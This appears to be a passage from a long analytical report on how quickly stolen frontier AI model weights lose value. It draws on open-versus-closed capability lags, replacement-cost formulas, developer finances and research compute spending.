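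Much of that decline, however, comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones. These newer models do not make the stolen copy cheaper to run, and once one that matches it is free to download, the thief may no longer need it.

Better chips can run the same model with less hardware and power, but only for those who can get them. By NVIDIA's measurements, Kimi K3 needs 18 times as many H200s as GB300s for each agent. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports early figures in which the next generation, Vera Rubin, produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as GB300s on DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are the vendor's own best results, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them. If the gain is even a third as large, export controls on new chips will limit the use of stolen models as well as the training of new ones.

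Software can make a model run much faster on existing chips. vLLM's developers made Kimi K3 answer a single user about three times as fast by adding a small model that guesses several tokens ahead for the large one to check. They could do this because Moonshot had published the weights and worked with outside engineers. Even with that help, Quilici and colleagues found that vLLM could not handle long agent tasks on one of AMD's main chips in the first week. Someone who stole a model of unfamiliar design would have to do such work alone, unless they had also taken the developer's inference code.

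Cheaper inference also helps everyone else. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4 times a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in capacity for agents at 4.6 times in a year. The chip limit may well ease within a year or two for a use that needs a fixed amount of capacity, such as a gang running 100 agents to break into banks, but not for a use that depends on outdoing rivals, because they get the same price cut.

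## How quickly others match a frontier model

Someone eventually releases a model that is as good as a copied one and that the copy's holder could have used instead. In 2026 this has typically taken three to ten months, depending on the task and on how researchers measure it.

### Lag and replacement cost

Two simple formulas describe how a copy loses value. One uses the lag, which is the time between the first model to reach a capability and the moment a given follower reaches it. Suppose somebody copies a model on the day its developer releases it. If *L* is the lag of the best alternative that this holder could get anyway, and *d* is the time needed to put the copy to work, the holder has exclusive use for

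*L* − *d*.

A lag (*L*) of four months and a preparation time (*d*) of one month leave three months. If somebody copies the model *a* months after its release, the period shrinks to *L* − *a* − *d*. If a thief takes the model before its release, *a* is negative and the period is longer.

The other formula gives the replacement cost, or what it would cost at a given date to train a model as capable as an existing one:

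*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × *r*^(−*t*),

where *C*₀ is the original training cost, *t* is the time in years and *r* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. Ord put *r* at about 4. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train costs $250 million after one year and about $63 million after two. The cost halves every ln 2 / ln *r* years, which for *r* = 4 is six months.

Lag matters most to a holder who wants to be ahead of others, while someone choosing between copying a model and training one needs to know the replacement cost. At Ord's rate, stealing a year-old model saves the thief a quarter of what its developer paid.

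### Where the fourfold rate comes from

Ord's figure combines better training methods with cheaper computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the classic estimate for methods alone. It fits a formula to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, separating the effect of using more compute from the effect of using it better. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

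Halving every eight months is an improvement of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, per year. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, gives a similar split, with roughly 3 times from methods and 1.4 times from hardware. Multiplying 2.8 by 1.4 gives about 3.9, close to Ord's 4. But the uncertainty about methods makes *r* uncertain too, as the table shows for a model that cost $1 billion.

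| Compute needed halves every | *r*, with hardware | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 2.5 | $630 million | $400 million | $160 million |
| 8 months | 4 | $500 million | $250 million | $63 million |
| 5 months | 7.4 | $370 million | $135 million | $18 million |

The estimate by Ho and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest. Their data end in 2023 and measure how well a model predicts text, so they miss most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used newer data on the price of reaching a given benchmark score. They looked at open-weight models, to limit the effect of companies' pricing decisions, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. They found that the remaining improvement was roughly threefold each year. This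 is close to the older figure but supports it only weakly, because it measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

The formula also leaves out staff and failed experiments, covering only the compute for the final training run. It assumes the follower knows current methods and can buy chips at the market price. The real cost falls more slowly for a country under export controls or a company whose researchers don't know the latest techniques.

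For the best followers, though, the formula seems too pessimistic. At *r* = 4, matching a $1 billion model after four months would still cost $630 million, but figures Epoch AI published in May 2026 suggest that followers manage with far less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or one-eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Training methods that improved 2.8 times a year would have reduced the number of operations needed by less than half in that time.

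One such comparison can't establish the value of *r*. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, Moonshot may have trained on stronger models' answers, and the index may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. But the comparison is a reason not to treat the fourfold rate as an upper limit.

### What researchers have measured

The measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because an open-weight model is the alternative that almost any holder with enough chips has.

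Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each score that both had reached since January 2023, it measured how much later the first open model reached it than the first closed model. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI rounded to three in its headline, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points.

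The lag varied widely around that average. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. But when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it already matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened seven weeks later, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of the year. This time, for each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points. An 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

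Hacking ability has spread more slowly than general ability. In October Barry put the lag at six to seven months, using an index of hacking benchmarks on which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study from the AI Security Institute, had found four to seven months for an earlier version, GLM-5.2. The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test:

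- **Narrow tasks.** AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 problems, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.
- **A simulated company network.** The models had to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

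DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than on the narrow tasks. It fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also did not try to tune the open-weight models for hacking, so determined attackers might get better results from them.

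The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the recent jumps in hacking ability seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gave a partial answer within three months. On 29 September, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and a similar kind of ability does not make the two models equal. Still, this gap is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how long someone who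 stole Mythos Preview would have had hacking abilities that few others had.

The most recent figures, from 3 December, come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

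| What the researchers compared | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, same index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI's tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI's index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General ability, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 3 months |
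| General ability, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |

### Public and private tests

The last two rows of the table come from one comparison of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points. The comparison used a series of score thresholds for each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. The lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't access.

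The likely explanation is that some developers train their models on problems that closely resemble public tests. Epoch AI says its own estimate of four months may be too short for the same reason. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, though Kimi K3 may score higher on their set of benchmarks. They attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to the products Anthropic has built around its model.

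The eight-to-ten-month estimate may be too long, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where they sometimes perform slightly worse than on the developer's own servers. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one of the private benchmarks, and other closed models may have been exposed to questions from two more. This could have inflated the closed models' scores. The true lag in everyday work is uncertain, but it is probably longer than the public benchmarks indicate.

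### Why other figures differ

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what researchers count as a match. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is lenient because Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as matching a closed one unless the open model is significantly worse. If it had required a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months.

The measured lag also depends on which model researchers start from. Raschka starts from an open-weight model and looks back to the first closed model that scored at least as well. By this method, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind OpenAI's o1-preview. But the closed model may have been much better. Cloutier and colleagues start from the closed model and count forward until an open-weight model equals it. On their tests, R1 was still 12 points short of o1-preview. Only a revised R1, released in May 2025, closed the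 gap, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release, which is twice Raschka's figure.

The longer figure is the relevant one for somebody who copied o1-preview on its first day, because it measures the time until an equal model was free to download. Nobody can yet calculate this lag for today's best model, since the model that will match it does not exist. Most published lags therefore describe past models, and they are likely to underestimate how long a copy of a new model will stay ahead if the frontier has just advanced a lot.

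A lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Lags measured at release are therefore shorter than the lag on an average day.

The choice of tests can matter as much as the method. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the frontier in July 2024, and Raschka put it 71 days behind. But on the four older benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues used for that period, it was only the first open-weight model to overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had long since surpassed. Epoch AI's publication list *Open-weight models* includes a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

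Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts a lag into a difference in ability. Mozilla, which promotes open models, used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. It found a lag of about 4.4 months. If the task length that closed models can handle doubles every *T* months, a lag of *L* months means that they can handle tasks

2^(*L*/*T*)

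times as long as open-weight models can. With *T* at 5.5 months, that is 1.74 times. For a task well within both models' range, such a difference matters little, but for a task near the limit it can decide whether the model succeeds at all.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Researchers also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles, closing as others work out how a leading company made an advance and reopening with the next advance. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open-weight models take to catch up with an era's first leading closed model has roughly halved from each era to the next. In the current era, open-weight models caught up with Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and with GPT-5.2 in 6 months.

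Three eras are very few from which to infer a trend, and the lag has fallen by considerably less than half, from eight and a half months to six. Leading companies also release models more often now. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 120 days on average in the previous era and have released one every 51 days in the current era. A follower eight and a half months behind was therefore about two releases behind in the previous era, while one six months behind now is between three and four releases behind.

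AISI also found that the gap in hacking is shrinking. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, but in 2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found the opposite for general ability, where the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, and has grown since. The two findings cover different skills, but the choice of starting date also matters. A trend measured from the month of R1's release is likely to show open-weight models falling behind, while one measured from just before it may show them catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks another Artificial Analysis index, shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3, less than a month before R1.

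In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) showed the danger of extending such lines. On that same index, a straight line through the shrinking lag reached zero on 3 December. But when Dborin averaged the lag over all 18 of the firm's benchmarks, the line was almost flat at just under five months. When 3 December came, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The safest reading of these studies is that the average lag has varied within a range of several months without a clear trend.

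### Models that developers have not released

All these measurements start when a closed model becomes available to customers or outside testers, but its developer has had it for longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days between finishing its training and releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a company holds a finished model for *h* months before release, a matching open-weight model that appears *L* months after the release comes *L* + *h* months after the company gained that ability.

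How far Amazon's Ergo lagged depends heavily on the start date. Raschka's figure of 177 days runs from the general release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June to 3 December. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable when Anthropic announced it on 7 April, Ergo was 240 days behind. Cloutier and colleagues consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Fable. In that case, Ergo was 291 days behind, or more than nine months.

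Companies may also never fully release some of their models, for reasons of safety, cost or competition. Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public test results, so the strongest closed models may be missing from the comparison.

This correction is important for theft, because a thief who copies a model on the day its training ends gains the additional *h* months, which for GPT-4 would have been over seven. It matters less for comparing developers, because followers also spend time testing and preparing their models. If Moonshot holds its models back for as long as Anthropic does, the lag between their internal models equals the lag between their releases. Moonshot probably holds them for less time, but outsiders can't measure either period reliably.

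### From the average lag to a particular holder

Open-weight models are only one alternative to a stolen model, and a given thief may have a better or worse one, with a different lag. The next table applies the formula *L* − *d* to several holders, assuming that each copies a model on its release day and needs a month to get it running.

| Holder and purpose | Best alternative | Lag | Exclusive use |
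|---|---|---|---|
| Company or ministry, general work | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | 2 months |
| American agency that may not use Chinese models | Amazon Ergo | 6 months | 5 months |
| Hacking group | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | 5–6 months |
| Customer doing work that the developer allows | The closed model itself | None | None |
| Rival frontier developer | Its own newest model | Under 2 months | Under 1 month |

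The copy in the second row could well be legal, for example if a developer installs a model on a government's own machines. The last row relies on a single case. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Raschka dates Fable 5.1's release to 1 September. A company with a model that good would gain little time by stealing Fable 5.1, although it might learn something from it.

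A Chinese developer falls between the first and last rows. Its lag behind the frontier is probably shorter than the best open-weight model's three months, because it can use its own unreleased models, which may be better than anything it has published. A state with no developers of its own depends entirely on what others publish.

Limited hardware can also lengthen the lag. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year or less. Someone with only such a chip therefore has a much weaker alternative to a frontier model than a company with a server does. But that person couldn't run a stolen frontier model either, so the longer lag doesn't make theft more worthwhile.

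The one month allowed for preparation is also a guess. A team that already runs large open-weight models might need only a few days, while one that has to write its own inference code for an unfamiliar design could take most of a three-month lead. When the lead is that short, being able to set up the stolen model quickly helps almost as much as stealing a newer one.

### A lag that persists but stays short

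Since 2023, followers have never been much more than a year behind the frontier, but they have not caught up permanently. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in a "state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

People who believe power lies in the weights can point out that the lag persists. At any time, a few companies have models that can do things no freely available model can, and a thief who stole the weights of one could have those abilities several months before a freely available model matched them. If the developer has not yet released the model, the thief's lead may be most of a year.

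People who believe that power lies in training capacity can point to the short lag. No single model has kept its holder ahead for long, and the leading companies stay ahead because they keep making new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic together release a model every 51 days, so a thief who wanted to keep up with the frontier would have to steal again several times a year.

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek repeatedly closed the gap by training new models with their own researchers and large numbers of chips, which favours the capacity view. Millions of people could download the same open-weight models, but few of them have produced anything close to the frontier. This comparison is not quite fair to the weights view, since the downloaded models were already behind and most people who downloaded them were not trying to build a successor. It still suggests that having a good model's weights is far from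 enough to make the next one.

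## What a model earns before it is replaced

The owner of a capital good, such as a ship or a factory, pays for it up front and earns the money back over years of use. A frontier model is similar, except that competitors start to match it within months. Company accounts therefore give another measure of how long a model's weights stay valuable, in dollars instead of benchmark scores.

### The accounts of GPT-5

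Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) asked in *Can AI companies become profitable?* whether OpenAI's GPT-5 had paid for itself. They published their estimates for Epoch AI in January and revised them in March, after people familiar with the matter responded. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. No separate figures exist for single models, so the estimates cover everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including ChatGPT subscriptions and access to older models.

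The estimates rest on press reports and statements by OpenAI:

1. **Revenue.** OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Steady growth between those points gives about $6 billion for the four months.
2. **Inference.** OpenAI reportedly had 33% of its 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion left after paying for inference, which therefore cost about $8.8 billion. The share for GPT-5's four months is about $4 billion.
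3. **Gross profit.** That leaves about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%.
4. **Research.** OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. The study counts only the nearly four months between the release of an earlier model, o3, and that of GPT-5, which cost about $5 billion.

So OpenAI spent more than twice as much on research just before GPT-5's release as it made in gross profit while GPT-5 was its flagship. At a gross profit of half a billion dollars a month, it would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion, or somewhat less if sales kept growing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's base model within three months. Sevilla and colleagues suggest treating frontier models as "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", which has to earn its money before a competitor or successor makes it obsolete.

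The result depends heavily on which costs one subtracts.

| Costs subtracted from $6 billion of revenue | What is left |
|---|---|
| Inference for paying customers only | Nearly $4 billion |
| All inference, including for free users | About $2 billion |
| All inference, plus non-research staff, marketing and administration | About zero |
| The same, plus Microsoft's reported 20% share of revenue | A loss of more than $1 billion |
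| All inference, plus nearly four months of research | A loss of about $3 billion |

The third row is the least certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how its staff divide their time between research and running products. The study's interval for that margin runs from −30% to 10%. Counting all of OpenAI's sales also overstates what GPT-5 earned, since many subscribers would have kept paying for the older models if it had not been released.

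### Amodei's picture of each model as a company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a more favourable view of the same business. He explained it in August 2025 to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a commentary on the interview, quotes his example at length. In his example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also trains a $1 billion model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it trains one for $10 billion. The company's annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million to $8 billion, although each model brings in twice what it cost to train. "If every model was a company," Amodei said, "the model in this example is actually profitable."

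A short formula shows when the losses end. Suppose that training a model costs *T*, that the model earns *m* times as much the following year, and that the next model costs *g* times as much to train. The company's result for that year is

*mT* − *gT* = (*m* − *g*)*T*.

In Amodei's example *m* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the company loses eight times what it spent on the previous model. It makes a profit when *g* falls below *m*, which happens if training costs grow more slowly or customers pay much more.

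Amodei added inference costs in a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion, while the company spends $10 billion on its successor. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. He called these numbers stylised and declined to give Anthropic's own.

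Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that a company that stopped training would be profitable for about two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei had already conceded that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and have no demand. They disagreed about what happens once training costs level off. Patel thought profits would still require constant progress. Amodei expected three or four companies to stay profitable, as in cloud computing, because entry is expensive and their models have different strengths.

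The commentary on the Collison interview raises another difficulty with Amodei's scheme, which requires every model to earn twice its cost even as costs rise tenfold. If an open-weight model matches a $10 billion model after six months, the developer may not have time to earn $20 billion from its own.

### Which costs belong to one model

Part of the disagreement is about margins. Amodei's second example has a gross margin of 75%, compared with about 30% for GPT-5. Free users explain much of the difference. OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, so its margin on them alone was about 66%.

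The larger disagreement is over which research costs to count. Amodei counts the cost of training each model against its revenue, while Sevilla and colleagues count everything OpenAI spent on research over nearly four months against GPT-5's, including salaries and failed experiments. Revenue is four times the training cost in Amodei's example, but GPT-5's revenue was only 1.2 times that research spending.

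Neither way of dividing the costs is obviously right. Work on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, probably helped to make GPT-5, so the $5 billion may be too low. Some of the $5 billion will also help to make GPT-6, so it may be too high. If *R* is research spending in the period, *c* the share of its value that carries over to later models, and *E* the cost of the earlier research that GPT-5 used, a fair charge to GPT-5 is

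*E* + (1 − *c*)*R*.

With *R* at $5 billion and gross profit at $2 billion, GPT-5 broke even only if *c* was at least 60%, even ignoring *E*.

So either GPT-5 failed to earn back its cost, or at least $3 billion of the $5 billion in research spending paid for methods, data and experience that OpenAI could use again. Both possibilities count against using a model's cost to measure what its weights are worth. If GPT-5 did earn back its cost, most of the research money bought things that OpenAI kept. Someone who copied the weights would have got only part of this, through whatever the weights reveal about how OpenAI made them.

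A model that loses money can still be a good investment. Sevilla and colleagues point out that it demonstrates progress, which attracts customers and helps the company raise money for the next model. Someone holding a secret copy can't use it to attract customers or raise money.

### A theory of why models lose value

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, offer a formal account of this kind of depreciation. They assume that customers choose among *N* companies by comparing how capable and how expensive their models are. If company *i* has a model of capability *K*ᵢ and charges price *p*ᵢ, its market share is

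*s*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ^θ e^(−*p*ᵢ) / Σ *K*ⱼ^θ e^(−*p*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the companies and θ measures how strongly customers prefer the more capable model. With four equal companies, each has 25% of the market. If θ is 2.5, the value the paper uses, and one company improves its model by 10% at an unchanged price, its share rises to about 30% and the others fall to about 23%. Their models work exactly as before but earn less.

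From this the paper derives an approximate yearly rate at which a model loses value:

δ = δ₀ + [1 + θ(1 − 1/*N*)]*g* + δ₂ × gap.

Here δ₀ covers wear on servers and upkeep of code, *g* is the growth rate of the technological frontier, and the last term is an extra penalty for a company whose model trails the leader's. Even the leader loses value if it stops investing. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

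The paper sets δ₀ at 8% and *g* at 10% a year. With these values, the formula gives a loss of about 37% a year for a leader that stops. The paper's description of its simulation gives a baseline of 23%, which does not follow from these values. At 37%, a model would take nearly two years to lose half its value. GPT-5's four months as flagship suggest a much faster loss. For value to halve in six months, the frontier would have to grow by about 45% a year in the paper's units.

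In one simulation, a single company raises its research investment by half. Within five years it has almost the entire market, and the value of its competitors' models falls towards zero even though their capability keeps growing. This result illustrates what the assumptions imply and is not evidence that real markets behave this way. The simulation assumes that switching supplier costs nothing, that a model is worth what it adds to sales, and that the frontier grows steadily regardless of what any company does.

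### Whether models have begun to pay for longer

Sevilla and colleagues thought models could stay relevant for longer than GPT-5 had, partly because business contracts last longer than individual subscriptions. Their follow-up was inconclusive. GPT-5.2 earned OpenAI about $2 billion in gross profit in its first three months, as much as GPT-5 had earned in four. But research for the two models had cost more than $7 billion, and their combined gross profit was about $4 billion, a gap that three more months of sales might have closed.

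Better data came on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company files before it first sells shares to the American public. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models at most six months old.

Fast growth alone could produce the 80% figure, so it doesn't prove that models have short lifetimes. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters of the year. If the 80% describes the second quarter, older models earned less than $2.3 billion. That is close to what all of Anthropic's models were earning per quarter at the end of 2025, when Amodei put annual revenue at $9–10 billion. Older models may therefore have lost few sales while new ones brought in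 nearly all the growth. If the 80% describes the third quarter, older models earned less than $3.4 billion, well below the first quarter's total, and many customers must have stopped using them.

Either way, the figure is not evidence that lifetimes have lengthened. Release dates do not suggest it either. Anthropic followed Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, though a minor update does not always end a model's useful life.

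A developer can clearly earn more in the same few months than it could before. Anthropic took in nearly three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as OpenAI did during GPT-5's four months. It reported its first operating profit in the second quarter, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third. Azhar thought that payments to the company's foundation might still turn the third quarter into a small loss. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, growing fourfold a year. Even so, the company's current sales roughly covered its current research. In Amodei's 2025 example, profits came only once training costs levelled out. But he also said in the Patel interview that a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and so bought too little compute for research.

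OpenAI still fits the older pattern. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

The same quarter offers a rough test of the theory that developers lose business when their models fall behind. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth to a period when its models had become weaker relative to OpenAI's, though seasonal effects and customers' concerns about data retention may also have contributed. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45%, against about 50% for OpenAI, and its share of the two companies' combined revenue stayed at about 63%. One quarter proves little, but under Zhang and Zhang's model, a substantial difference in quality would probably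 have caused a larger shift.

Switching costs are a likely reason. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months but says switching costs do not decay in the same way. Many companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software. Some of the revenue that appears to come from a model therefore comes from the products and contracts around it, which someone who copied the weights would not get.

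### What a copy is worth to someone who sells nothing

A government that runs a model for its own use has no customers to lose, so the depreciation in these accounts mostly does not apply to it. The developer's earnings still roughly limit how much money the government can save by running a copy. A ministry that would otherwise buy $100 million of access avoids the developer's margin but still has to pay for inference. At OpenAI's 2025 margin on paying users, it would save about $66 million if it used its chips as efficiently as OpenAI does. A small operator usually cannot, so it would save less and might save nothing.

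The other benefits do not appear in any developer's revenue. Customers cannot buy uses that the developer forbids, such as help with a weapon, so sales figures don't measure what those uses would be worth to a state. They also don't include the value of keeping requests secret. Even for permitted uses, competition between developers can keep the price far below what a customer would pay without an alternative.

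*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes the case for control most forcefully. Grogan argues that a government that holds the weights "commands the capability on its own terms", whatever happens to the supplier's policies or finances. The essay is a polemic, and its claim that large developers' business was collapsing looks weak now that Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since March, when the essay appeared. The argument about control does not depend on that claim, but it concerns open-weight models, so it gives a state little reason to steal a secret one.

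## The computing power that goes into finding the next model

The research spending that GPT-5 may never have earned back covered far more than training the model. Developers use most of their research compute to find out what to train, and only a minority to train the models they release. A weights file holds the result of that search. The value of a stolen copy depends partly on whether a rival needs to repeat the search and has the chips to do so.

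### What the search consists of

Developers usually test an idea on a small model first, because a run with a hundredth of the final model's compute costs about a hundredth as much. They then retest the successful ideas at larger scales, since some improvements disappear as models grow. Before an expensive run, they also rehearse it with "derisking" runs to catch problems early.

Other research compute goes to synthetic data, which is text or worked solutions that existing models generate to train a new one. Some goes to models that the developer finishes but never releases. The developer also pays for chips while they sit idle between runs or work on jobs that crash.

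These activities take up a large part of an AI company's budget. Epoch AI broke down the spending of three companies in 2025, using press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute, including final runs | 42% | 45% | 59% |
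| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

### How small a share the final run takes

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) separates the cost of final runs from the rest of that spending. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed what they spent on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared one year of each company's spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released over a year. They started the release year one quarter later than the spending year because developers pay for a model's research months before its release.

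They converted the number of arithmetic operations in each training run into dollars with the formula

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. NVIDIA's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. A run of 10²⁴ operations would then cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to reflect this uncertainty in the results.

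| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Cost of final runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |
| Other research compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

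The OpenAI column comes from an earlier estimate and is less certain than the others. Epoch AI based it on leaked documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8%.

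MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the research compute still includes work on them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending leaves out the chips it owns.

The percentages also measure spending rather than the number of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a long final run does. If OpenAI's experiments were half as efficient, its final runs would account for about 18% of operations, compared with 9.6% of spending. That is still a minority, and the finding that most research compute goes to other work seems secure for these three companies. It is less clear how much of that other work counts as searching for the next model, because it includes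 generating synthetic data, which can be used to train the final model.

### What a thief skips and what a follower skips

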